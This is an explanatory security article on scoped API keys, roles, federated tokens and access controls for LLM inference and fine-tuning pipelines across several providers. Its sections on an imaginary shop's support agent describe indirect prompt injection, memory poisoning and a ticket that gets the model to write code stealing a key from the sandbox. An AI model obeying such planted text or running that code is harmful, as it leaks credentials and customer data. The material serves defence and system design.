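# Scoped API keys and access controls for model inference and fine-tuning

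## Inference endpoints, fine-tuning pipelines and the attackers they face

Most companies that use a large language model send text from their programs over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI or Microsoft, which runs the model and sends text back. The network address that receives the text is called an inference endpoint. Some customers also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The steps from uploading the examples to deploying the new model make up a fine-tuning pipeline. An API key, a long secret string that a program attaches to each request, usually gives access to both the endpoint and the pipeline.

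An API key can have a scope, which is the list of actions and resources it allows. One key might only allow queries to a single model, while another allows its holder to upload training data, start training jobs and create more keys. A narrower scope limits what a thief can do with a stolen key and what a program can do if someone tricks it. But the scope check covers only the caller and the requested action, not the text the model reads, and many attacks on AI systems arrive as text.

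One example is an imaginary online shop with a support assistant. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools as well as answering questions. The shop's parts are ordinary.

| Part of the assistant | What it does | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat service | Sends each customer's question to a hosted model and returns the answer | Call one model |
| Memory | Keeps notes on past conversations in a searchable store and fetches the ones that match a new question | Read and write notes |
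| Sandbox | Runs short programs that the model writes, for example to add up a refund, in an isolated environment | Run code on the data of one conversation |
| Monthly training | Turns last month's customer tickets into examples and fine-tunes the model on them | Upload files, start jobs, deploy a model |

### From key to answer

When a customer asks where her parcel is, the chat service searches the memory store for notes about her, joins the shop's instructions, the notes and her question into one block of text (the prompt), and sends it to the provider's inference endpoint. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, a request to its models carries the key after the word "Bearer" in a header, a labelled field sent before the prompt. If the account belongs to several organisations, or the key is an older one that reaches several projects, two more headers name the organisation and project OpenAI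 should count the usage towards.

The server validates the key before the model runs. The response headers include an ID for the request, the organisation behind it and the number of requests the caller has left before reaching a limit. OpenAI recommends that customers log the request IDs. A customer's chat service can also attach its own ID of up to 512 characters, which OpenAI records so that its support staff can trace a request even if the connection dropped before any answer arrived. OpenAI offers these features for troubleshooting, but a customer that keeps such a log also has a list of the calls it made, and a gap between that list and OpenAI's usage figures suggests that somebody else has the key.

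### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Validating a request involves authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which establishes what that caller may do. Saltzer and Schroeder defined both terms in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, along with "principal", their term for whoever holds the permissions and is therefore "the unit of accountability in a computer system". The principal behind the chat service's key should be a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. If the engineer who set up the assistant gave it her own key instead, the provider's records would attribute every customer conversation to her, and the assistant might inherit her other permissions.

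A server refuses an invalid credential differently from a valid one that doesn't permit the request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for sending this kind of credential, specifies error 401, "invalid_token", for a credential that is malformed, expired or revoked. Error 403, "insufficient_scope", means that the credential is valid but the request needs more than it allows, and the server may add which scope would have been enough. Jones and Hardt wrote the standard for OAuth, which lets a person authorize one program to act for her at another service without giving it her password, but they note that the method works for tokens from any source.

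A scope is a list of case-sensitive words separated by spaces. No central registry defines these words, and each issuer decides what its own words allow, so an administrator who moves from one provider to another can't assume that a familiar word has the same effect. The key's owner has limits too, and a request's effective permission is what both the key and its owner allow. For example, a key that lists "deploy models" can't be used to deploy any if its owner isn't allowed to.

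An API key is usually a bearer credential. Jones and Hardt explain that anyone who holds such a token can use it in every way that any other holder can, without proving control of a cryptographic key. The server can therefore verify only that the caller has the key, and it infers the caller's identity from that. For this reason, their standard advises against putting tokens in web addresses, which servers tend to log, and OpenAI tells customers to keep keys out of browsers and apps and to load them on the server from an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program) or a key management service.

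OpenAI says that revoking a key takes effect within a few seconds, whereas most other changes that affect whether a key works take up to 15 minutes and sometimes longer. If a key leaks, the shop should therefore revoke it rather than edit its permissions. OpenAI gives no reason for the delay, but reusing the results of earlier access checks would explain it. Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to check every access to every object, and to be sceptical of schemes that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check.

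### From data file to deployed model

At the end of the month a script collects resolved tickets and writes them to a JSONL file, one record per line. Each record is a short conversation containing the shop's instructions, a customer's message, and the reply the model should learn to give. The script uploads the file, and the provider gives it an ID. A second request creates the fine-tuning job and must name a base model, the training file's ID and a training method, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and suggests starting with fifty good ones.

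Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide for its Foundry platform, describes how the service trains and deploys a custom model. The service first checks that the training file has the right format and character encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. The job may then wait in a queue before training, which takes minutes to hours. After each full pass through the file, the service saves a checkpoint, a working version of the model that the customer can deploy or train further. The last three checkpoints remain available. Once the customer deploys a version behind an endpoint, the chat service calls it by name like any other model. Someone with the Foundry User role may train a model, but deploying it requires the Owner role or a custom role with the same permissions.

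None of this concerns the content of the tickets, and the file check covers only format. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and help with illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in one category fail. A batch of tickets that taught the assistant a wrong address for returned goods would probably pass both checks, because the file is well formed and no category covers postal addresses. The error could also carry over to later models, since both providers let a customer use a fine-tuned model as the base for the next job.

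OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and since 2 July the restriction has also covered those that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned remain available until OpenAI retires the underlying base model, so keys that can call them will matter for longer than keys that can train them.

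### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Each of the shop's keys should follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also shortens investigations. If only the monthly script can upload training files and a strange file turns up, the shop has one program to examine instead of four.

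They paired this with a rule to deny access by default and grant only what somebody can justify. A mistake in a list of permissions usually shows up fast, because a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets a request through unnoticed. They offered such principles as warnings, not absolute rules, which seems right, because an organization that breaks one has a reason to look again but may still decide the result is acceptable.

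Least privilege helps less when a program needs its permissions and someone else can direct how it uses them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The billing records were in the same directory, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

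Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file were already so complicated that Hardy's last written version had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

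He concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. He came to favour capabilities as the remedy. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use the object it names. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output's destination. The user would have no ticket for the billing file, and so could not have the compiler write the output there.

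An API key resembles such a ticket, since holding it is enough. But it lacks the part of the idea that would have saved the bills. The chat service presents the same key for every customer, so the provider cannot tell from the key which customer a request is for.

### Text that steers the deputy

The compiler's user had to type a file name into the right slot, but a language model can follow instructions anywhere in its prompt. Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content that a model reads and then follows. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system. This indirect form of the attack matters most for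 the shop, because strangers write its tickets.

David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack completely, because a database has a way to accept input that it will never treat as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and says designers may never fully remove the weakness. He bases this argument on how the models work, not on measurements, and acknowledges active research on training models to rank instructions above data. Akamai, a security vendor, reports that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 list of risks to language-model applications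 from OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software weaknesses.

He takes the confusion as given, so he advises putting ordinary, predictable software around the model to restrict what it can do. When the model processes text from some party, its privileges should be limited to those that party would have. For example, while the assistant reads a customer's ticket, it should be able to look up her orders but nobody else's. This is close to Hardy's remedy, except that software outside the deputy separates the authorities, because the deputy cannot do so alone.

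Agent memory is text that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Memory poisoning plants false or hostile entries there, so a single message from an attacker can affect conversations weeks later. OWASP (2025) lists it among the ten main risks of agentic applications and cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. In the shop, a ticket claiming that "customers with code 7 always get a full refund" would do harm if the assistant saved it as a note about shop policy. Who can write and read such notes matters more than how they are worded.

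Remote code execution means that an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's computer. The classic route is a bug in software that listens on a network. Agents have added another, since many of them write and run code. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes that risk as agents running unsafe code without proper isolation or review. The shop's sandbox runs code by design, so its risk depends on what that code can reach, especially whether it can reach a key.

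### Four attackers

The provider's server cannot distinguish someone using a stolen key from the shop, so authentication succeeds and only the key's scope and lifetime limit what the thief can do. A thief with the chat service's key can run one model at the shop's expense, but if the shop used a single broad key for everything, the thief can also replace the training file or deploy a different model. OpenAI's separate admin keys, which cover users, projects, other keys and audit logs, are the worst to lose.

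The access check can't detect a paying customer with bad intentions, because the account is genuine, the key belongs to it, and the key allows the request, which might be for a thousand fraudulent emails. Scopes don't stop such customers either, because they set the scopes themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder already thought the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Authentication does identify the account, so the provider can suspend it after discovering the misuse some other way, such as through OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models.

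Another attacker is an outsider who has no key and can only plant text in a support ticket or a product review. The shop's own service sends that text to the provider under its valid credential, so the provider's log shows a normal call. The scope check refuses a request only if the model acts on the text and tries something beyond its scope, such as reading the full customer list. The assistant is allowed to read tickets, store notes about them and train on them, so one hostile ticket can enter the prompt, the memory and next month's model without a refused request.

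An intruder who has compromised a server, or a software package that the server loads, can often read the API key from the running program. Restricting requests to certain network addresses doesn't stop the intruder, because the calls come from the company's own machines. Replacing the key doesn't help while the intruder still has access, since they can read the new one too. Using separate keys on separate machines limits the damage, so that an intruder in the chat service can call the model but can't touch the training job. If a company hosts its own model, an intruder who breaks into the server running it can use the model without passing the key check.

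One person can also be several of these attackers at different stages. For example, an attacker submits a ticket that gets the model to write a few lines of code. The sandbox runs the code, which finds a key left in an environment variable and sends it to the attacker. Revoking the key locks the attacker out within seconds, but the ticket remains in the memory store.

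## How a provider checks what a scoped key may do

For every request, the provider works out a key's effective permission from the limits on the key and on its owner. What an intruder gains from a key left in a sandbox depends on that permission. OpenAI publishes its rule and a table of each role's permissions, so an administrator can work out in advance what a given key will allow.

### From organisation to key

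At OpenAI, a customer's top-level account is called an organisation, and it contains projects, each with its own keys, files and limits. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, nobody can move files, assistants or stored conversations out of the project where they were created, and people outside that project can't open them unless they are administrators. If the shop keeps its support assistant in one project and the marketing team's experiments in another, a thief with a marketing key can't read the training files made from customers' tickets.

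Fine-tuned models follow the same rule, except that other projects can use models trained in the Default project, which every organisation has and nobody can delete. This is useful for sharing a model, but it would surprise an organisation that relies on project boundaries to restrict access.

Roles determine what people and programs may do within a project. A role is a bundle of permissions, each of which pairs a type of resource with an action such as read, write or request. OpenAI offers ready-made roles, including owner, member and viewer for a project, and lets administrators create their own. The member role allows creating model responses, uploading files and starting fine-tuning jobs, so a chat service with this role could start a job to retrain the model it calls. The same permissions apply in the web dashboard, where the Upload button is disabled for people who don't have permission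 to write files.

The chat service needs its own identity to hold a role. OpenAI's guide *Manage service accounts with Terraform* (Terraform is a tool that sets up cloud services from configuration files) starts with a service account that has no role and therefore no access. The administrator creates a custom role whose only permission, api.responses.write, lets a program send a prompt and receive an answer, then assigns the role to a group containing the account. Any account that joins the group later gets the same role, so the shop shouldn't add the monthly training script to the group and then widen the role to suit it. Finally, the administrator creates a key for the account and lists the key's scopes.

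### The rule as a formula

The effective permission of a request is the key's scopes intersected with the union of its owner's roles:

E = S ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ)

A request's permissions are E = S ∩ (R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ), where S is the set of permissions listed on the key and R₁ to Rₙ are the permissions in each role that the owner holds. The request may therefore do only what both the key and at least one of the owner's roles allow. OpenAI explains that a key's scopes can restrict a service account further, but can't grant it anything outside its role.

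A key's scopes therefore can't give it permissions that its owner's roles lack, but giving the owner another role can widen what a broad key may do. Suppose the shop's engineer is already a project member, and an administrator tries to limit her by adding a custom role that can only create responses. Her permissions don't change, because they are the union of what her roles allow, which still includes everything in the member role. The administrator also has to remove the member role. OpenAI tells customers not to give a service account the built-in member or owner role when a custom role would do.

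If the owner loses every role, the right-hand side of the formula is empty and the key can do nothing, whatever its scopes. OpenAI reports whether each project key's owner still has access to the project, so an administrator can find keys whose owners have left. Those keys are worth deleting even though they no longer work, because under the formula they would work again if the owner rejoined the project.

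OpenAI is less clear about which roles belong in the union. For the dashboard, it combines the owner's organisation and project roles. For a request made with a project key, it checks that the owner has "some project role" with the permission. For example, an engineer might be a reader in the organisation and a viewer in the shop's project. The reader role allows requests to models and the viewer role doesn't, so on a literal reading she could query a model in the dashboard but not with her key. But OpenAI also says that organisation roles apply in every project and that the same permissions govern the dashboard and the API, which suggests that both should work. OpenAI advises customers to test access from a non-owner account in both places, which is worthwhile in cases like this one.

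### The support assistant's key

The table below applies the formula to five requests. The "narrow key" and the custom role each include only api.responses.write, while the "All key" has every scope. For the viewer, the table follows OpenAI's rule that a key request needs a project role.

| Request | Narrow key, custom role | Narrow key, project viewer | All key, project viewer | All key, project member |
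| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer a customer's question | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| List the available models | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Read a training file | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Upload a training file | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Start a fine-tuning job | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

With the narrow key and the custom role, the assistant can answer customers and do nothing else at OpenAI. Narrowing only the key or only the role would have the same result, but narrowing both protects the shop against later mistakes. If a colleague sets the key to All while looking for a bug, the role still blocks the training job, and if somebody gives the account the member role, the key still blocks it.

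If a project viewer owns the narrow key, every request fails. The key only allows creating responses, which the viewer role does not allow, so the two have no permissions in common. The key is still valid, which can make the problem hard to find.

A viewer with an All key can't send prompts to a model but can read stored files, including the training file with a month of customer conversations. A thief who copied that key could take the data without running a model, so the shop's usage figures might look normal. An administrator should check which files a viewer can read before assigning the role.

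The narrow key doesn't stop a malicious support ticket from reaching the model, but if the model follows the ticket's instructions and a tool call uses the key to request a training job, OpenAI refuses the request. The key's scopes have no effect on the memory store or the sandbox, which the shop runs itself.

The narrow key may need another permission. *Missing scopes*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a customer's service-account key that had permission to list models and write to the Responses API. OpenAI refused its requests because the key lacked a scope called model.request, and they worked once the customer changed the key to All. *API Key Permissions UI*, another forum post, gives a narrower fix, which is to set "Model Capabilities" to "Request". These are customers' accounts, and OpenAI's own guide uses api.responses.write alone, so the shop has to try the key to find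 out whether it needs the extra permission.

Adding model.request would also give the key access to chat completions, audio, images and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text for searching). Someone who stole the key could spend money on these but couldn't use them to read the training files. The customer in the forum thread *API Key Permissions UI* logged the refusal as error 401, although the HTTP standard calls for 403. A monitor that counts only 403s would miss such refusals.

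### What a new key may do

OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists three levels for a key that belongs to a person. The default, All, gives full permissions, which are much broader than those of the assistant's key. Restricted lets the creator choose scopes for each resource, such as none, read or write. Read Only gives read permission for every endpoint, which may include files the shop would rather keep private, as in the viewer's case.

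With an All key, S contains every permission, so E is whatever the owner's roles allow at the time. If an engineer moves from viewer to member, a key she created a year ago can upload training files, even though nobody edited it. A restricted key keeps its old limits when its owner gets a new role.

Service-account keys are also broad by default. When an administrator creates a service account in the dashboard, OpenAI immediately generates a key that can read and write all API resources in the project. The creation dialog has no permission controls, so the administrator has to narrow the key afterwards in the project's settings, and the change can take some minutes to apply. An administrator with an admin key can instead limit the key from the start by listing its scopes in a creation request to the Administration API.

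These defaults go against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access unless it is explicitly granted. They are convenient, presumably by design, because a new customer can make a first request without knowing about scopes. But nothing later prompts the customer to narrow the key.

### Limits on models, addresses and money

Scopes restrict only the type of request, so a thief with the chat service's key could run the most expensive model all night without exceeding its scope. OpenAI has other limits for this, most of which apply to the project. An owner can choose which models the project may use and set a rate limit for each one. The shop's assistant needs one model, so the shop could switch off the rest. OpenAI also offers an allowlist of network addresses, which only organisation owners can manage.

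Projects and organisations can also have a monthly spending limit, but it only monitors spending unless the owner turns on "Enforce a hard limit". With that setting on, OpenAI rejects requests over the limit with error 429 and a code that shows whether the project or the organisation has reached its limit. Enforcement lags slightly, so the final bill can be a little higher than the limit. Because the budget belongs to the project and not to the key, a thief who uses it up also takes the shop's assistant offline until somebody raises the limit or the next month begins. If the assistant has its own project, a key stolen from another team can't use up its budget, but it can still take the assistant offline by using up the organisation's limit.

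Microsoft separates access mainly by role. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI RBAC roles* (role-based access control), someone with the Cognitive Services OpenAI User role can call deployed models but can't manage deployments or see the keys. The Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor role also allows uploading datasets, fine-tuning and managing deployments, but still gives no access to keys. Managing keys requires a different role, Cognitive Services Contributor. This separation matters because anyone who can view keys can give others access. Roles with similar names can have different permissions. A Foundry User can train a model on Microsoft's newer platform, but a Cognitive Services OpenAI User can't.

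Modular, a model-hosting company, has only two scopes. "Model access" lets a key run any model available to the organisation, and "Developer access" lets it deploy models and manage infrastructure. As at OpenAI, the owner's role limits the key. But keys for service accounts always have the Developer role, and anyone in the organisation can view and copy them at any time. An employee with a weaker role could therefore get around the limits on her own key by copying one with Developer access.

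Google's restrictions are part of the key itself. An "API restriction" lists the Google services that a key can call, and an "application restriction" limits the network addresses, websites or mobile apps that can use it. As Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* explains, website restrictions are weak because they rely on a label that a browser sends with each request, and a script can fake it. A key's list of services can also be too long. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* notes that a key made through Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, covers 24 services, most of which the owner of a simple website probably won't use.

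Google added spending caps to the Gemini API after complaints about bills, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. One developer who said he had only translated text reported over $1,000 in charges for generating images. After he deleted all his keys, the debt grew by another $200 within 20 minutes. His report doesn't establish whether someone stole a key or Google billed him wrongly, but a cap would have limited the loss in either case.

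### How keys for maps opened Gemini

Google's most serious problem with scopes began long before Gemini. For over a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps and Firebase were not secrets. Its Maps instructions told them to paste the key into the page's HTML, where any visitor could read it. This was reasonable at the time, because the key mainly identified which customer's project to bill. Google still says that Firebase keys don't control access to an app's data, which depends on separate security rules.

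In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, a February 2026 post for the security company Truffle Security, Leon showed how these public keys became sensitive. For example, the shop's website might have a map of places to return parcels, with a working key that an engineer pasted into the page three years ago and everybody has forgotten. A developer then enables the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project and uploads some support tickets to try summarising them. The old map key can now call Gemini too. Leon found that Google gave no warning, asked for no confirmation and sent no email.

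The formula needs a small change to describe this. A standard Google key identifies a project but not a caller, so there are no owner's roles to put on the right-hand side. In their place is P, the set of services enabled in the project:

E = S ∩ P

New keys in Google Cloud were "Unrestricted" by default, so S contained every service and E was the same as P. Enabling Gemini enlarged P and gave every unrestricted key in the project access to it, including keys on public web pages. An OpenAI key set to All gains permissions in much the same way when its owner gets a new role, but OpenAI tells owners from the start to keep their keys secret. If the shop had put the map and the Gemini experiment in separate projects, or restricted the key to Maps, nobody could have used the key to call Gemini.

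An attacker with almost no skill could copy the key from the page's source and use it to list the project's files through the Gemini API. The key also gave access to the project's stored files and cached content, which might include documents and datasets. The attacker could also run models at the victim's expense, or exhaust the project's quota so that its own Gemini services stopped working.

To see how common this was, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web data. It found 2,863 live Google keys that could access Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One key on a Google product's website had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and the page did not use AI. Leon's team successfully used the key to request a list of Gemini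 models.

The 2,863 keys are only those found with Gemini access in one archive, and the count doesn't measure how many of their projects held private files or how many attackers had noticed the exposure. Around the same time, the mobile security company Quokka found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, The Hacker News reported, but that figure includes all kinds of Google keys, many of which may never have had access to Gemini.

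Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. The researchers sent examples from Google's own websites on 1 December, and the next day Google reclassified the report as a bug, raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini and promised to fix the underlying cause. In January it classified the problem as a privilege escalation, meaning that a credential had gained powers it should not have had. Google was still working on the fix on 2 February, and the researchers' 90-day wait before publishing ended on 19 February.

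Nobody knew then whether criminals had used the flaw. The Hacker News mentioned a Reddit user who claimed that a stolen Google Cloud key had cost him $82,314.44 in two days, when he usually spent $180 a month. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) also describes a developer who reported a bill of $1 million and a Canadian business owner who reported one of $10,000. These figures come from the victims, and at least some of the keys may have leaked in other ways, but they show how much a thief can spend with a single key when nothing limits the requests.

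Google has made the fix in stages. On 7 May 2026 it began to block unrestricted keys that had been idle for a long time. On 19 June the Gemini API stopped accepting any unrestricted keys, as Google announced on its developer forum. Truffle Security also reports that anyone creating a key in the Cloud Console now has to choose at least one service for it. New keys from AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, are a different type called authorization keys. Google attaches each one to a service account, so the key again has an owner, as the right-hand side of the formula requires. By default, these keys can call only the Gemini API. However, requests made with them don't appear in Google Cloud's usage metrics for service accounts, so an administrator can't use those metrics to look for abuse.

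Google planned to reject all remaining standard keys, restricted or not, in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it has. Abbi Labs, which bases its guide on Google's documentation, reports the rejection of unrestricted keys but does not mention a wider cut-off. Until Google rejects restricted keys too, a standard key with an explicit restriction still works if its list includes Gemini. The old problem therefore remains on a smaller scale, because a developer can add Gemini to the list on a public key. Abbi Labs warns that AI coding tools do this when they reuse an app's existing Firebase key for a new AI feature.

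Google's notice about the June change could lead to the same mistake. It told owners of unrestricted keys to restrict them to the Gemini API or create new ones. Restricting the shop's map key to the Gemini API would break the map and leave a working Gemini credential on a public page. The right fix is to limit the old key to Maps and create a separate Gemini key that stays on the server. Google gives similar advice for Firebase, where a key can be public only if its list of allowed APIs excludes Gemini.

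Plenty of Gemini keys are public even without a change of scope. Cybernews' *Hackers have it too easy* reports that Truffle Security later searched a collection of 58 billion files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 69,041 live Google credentials with access to Gemini, more than any other type of working secret. The collection dates from August 2025, so the owners had left those credentials active for about a year, and often longer. Many probably belonged to developers who created a Gemini key on purpose and then published it by accident, and a better default scope wouldn't have helped them.

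GitHub stops programmers from publishing many kinds of secrets, but it doesn't block Google keys by default. A Gemini key and a harmless Maps key begin with the same letters, so GitHub can't tell them apart. Leon criticised Google for using one format for both and argued that public identifiers and secret credentials should be separate. He suggests that owners of old Google keys check every project where Gemini is enabled, starting with the oldest keys, because developers are most likely to have published those when Google still told them it was safe.

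## Short-lived tokens and keeping secrets out of the model's reach

An API key normally works until somebody revokes it, and customers of both Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have left leaked keys active. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, cites research on 64,024 leaked AWS keys. 88% of them still worked, and their median age was five years.

A company can avoid much of this by replacing the stored key with a token that expires within an hour or so. If it uses agents, it also needs to keep the key away from the model altogether, because a key that enters a prompt can end up in logs, in saved notes and on other companies' servers.

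The shop's monthly training script is a good candidate for a short-lived token. Suppose it runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running programs on a schedule or whenever code changes. People usually save an OpenAI key in GitHub's settings, where every run uses it and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

### Exchanging an identity for a token

Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored key by using an identity the program already has. For example, GitHub can sign a statement identifying the job it is running and the repository (a project's code and its history) the job belongs to. OpenAI accepts that statement in exchange for a short-lived OpenAI token.

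An administrator has to prepare this once. She registers GitHub as an identity provider and creates a mapping, which pairs a list of required facts about the program with the service account that the program may act as. Each run then goes through the following steps, which OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* sets out:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a JSON Web Token, a piece of text containing "claims" (labelled facts about the job) and GitHub's digital signature.
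2. The job sends the identity token to OpenAI, along with the ID of the identity provider and the ID of the service account it wants to use. Neither ID is secret.
3. OpenAI checks the signature against GitHub's public keys and makes sure that the token hasn't expired. It also compares two claims with the values that the administrator registered. The issuer claim, iss, identifies who signed the token, and the audience claim, aud, identifies the service it is meant for.
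4. OpenAI compares the claims with the mapping. It continues only if exactly one active mapping matches on every row.
5. OpenAI returns an access token, which the job sends with its requests just as it would send a key.

The audience check matters when a program identifies itself to several companies. If the training script also uses a GitHub token to log in to a cloud storage service, someone at that service could forward the token to OpenAI. The signature would be genuine, but OpenAI would refuse the token because its audience is the storage service.

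OpenAI normally fetches the issuer's public keys and keeps them for ten minutes. If it doesn't recognise the signing key a token refers to, it fetches the keys again before rejecting the token, so GitHub can replace its signing keys without any work by the shop. A customer can upload the public keys instead, but then has to update them before its identity provider starts signing with a new key.

The access token lasts at most an hour and never outlives the identity token. OpenAI doesn't issue a refresh token, the longer-lived credential that many systems provide for getting the next access token. A job that needs more time therefore has to repeat the exchange with a valid identity token, and OpenAI checks the mapping again. OpenAI returns both a lifetime in seconds and an exact expiry time, and the exact time is safer to use. If a program receives an hour-long token five minutes after OpenAI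 issues it and counts an hour from receipt, it will keep using the token for five minutes after it expires.

The formula for a key's effective permission carries over, with the permissions on the mapping, M, in place of the key's scopes:

E = M ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ)

If the administrator leaves the mapping's permissions blank, the token can do whatever the service account's roles allow. The program can't widen this by asking for more scopes. OpenAI derives a federated token's permissions from the service account's project and organisation roles, which suggests that both kinds of role count, at least for service accounts.

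OpenAI doesn't accept federated tokens for its Administration API, so a company that manages users and keys through that API still has to store an admin key, which is the most dangerous credential.

### What a wildcard lets in

The mapping determines which jobs can get a token, and a loose one lets in jobs the administrator never considered. OpenAI's example mapping, for a repository called `my-org/my-repo`, checks the issuer and the subject claim, `sub`, which is the main description of the job. The subject claim must match `repo:my-org/my-repo:*`, where the asterisk stands for any ending.

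According to OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions*, GitHub builds the subject from details such as the repository, branch, tag, pull request or environment. A branch is a parallel version of the code, and "main" is usually the official one. A tag marks a particular version, and a pull request proposes a change for others to review. An environment is a named destination, such as "production", that can have its own protections in GitHub.

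OpenAI's example therefore adds a row for an attribute that OpenAI calculates from the token. This attribute joins the repository claim, an @ sign and the ref claim, which identifies the branch or tag that started the job. The result must be `my-org/my-repo@refs/heads/main`. The table compares the wildcard alone with the full mapping.

| Job that asks for a token | Ending of its subject | Wildcard alone | Wildcard and derived attribute |
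| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training job on main | `ref:refs/heads/main` | Admits | Admits |
| Training job on main, production environment | `environment:production` | Admits | Admits |
| Any job on a branch called test | `ref:refs/heads/test` | Admits | Refuses |
| Job on test, production environment | `environment:production` | Admits | Refuses |
| Job started by a version tag | `ref:refs/tags/v1.0.0` | Admits | Refuses |
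| Job that tests a pull request | `pull_request` | Admits | Refuses |
| Another job on main | `ref:refs/heads/main` | Admits | Admits |
| Job in a different repository | Has a different beginning | Refuses | Refuses |

With the wildcard alone, anyone who can create a branch in the repository can rewrite the training script and run it under the service account before a colleague sees the change. The derived attribute limits tokens to code on main, so if the shop requires a review before code reaches main, that review also protects the service account. OpenAI also warns against giving access to pull requests from untrusted forks, which are copies of the repository under other people's accounts, because they may run an attacker's code.

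The colon before the asterisk matters too, because `repo:my-org/my-repo*` would also match a repository called my-repo-old. OpenAI allows only one wildcard, which must come at the end of a value, after at least one other character.

As the table shows, the subject's ending changes when the job uses an environment. A rule requiring the exact subject for the main branch would lock the job out as soon as an engineer added one. The wildcard matches either ending, and the derived attribute still checks the branch. Two plain rows for the repository and ref claims would do the same, and OpenAI recommends that form in its GitHub guide.

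The full mapping still admits every job on main, even one that only checks spelling. OpenAI suggests also requiring the workflow_ref claim, which contains the path of the file that defines the job. It prefers this to the workflow's name because people can rename workflows and two workflow files can use the same name.

None of these rows helps if hostile code is running inside the right job. GitHub puts the address and credential for requesting an identity token in the job's environment variables, where a malicious package that the script installs can read them. The package can then request a token that passes every check, because the request comes from the training job on main.

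### How Anthropic does it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar exchange. In Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the equivalent of a mapping is a federation rule, and the program names the rule to use in its request. With OpenAI, the program instead names the service account, and OpenAI looks for the one mapping that fits.

At Anthropic, an administrator can set the access token's lifetime anywhere from 60 seconds to 24 hours. The default is an hour, although the setup wizard fills in ten minutes. Anthropic also caps the lifetime at twice the time left on the identity token, with a minimum of 60 seconds. If the identity token has five minutes left, the access token can last up to ten minutes at Anthropic but only five at OpenAI. Only Anthropic allows tokens that last a whole day, and only if the identity token lasts long enough, but a lifetime that long gives up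 much of the benefit of short-lived tokens.

If an identity token has a serial number, which most formats call jti, Anthropic by default accepts it only once, so somebody who copies it from a log after the exchange can't exchange it again. OpenAI's reference includes no such rule. Anthropic also refuses a program that restarts and presents the same identity token. An administrator can turn the check off, but only for all the rules that rely on the issuer at once, and Anthropic advises doing so as a last resort.

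The default permissions are broad here too. Unless the administrator chooses another scope, a federated token gets the same access as an ordinary key for the workspace, which is Anthropic's counterpart to a project. Until it expires, a stolen token with the default scope therefore gives a thief the same access as a stolen key.

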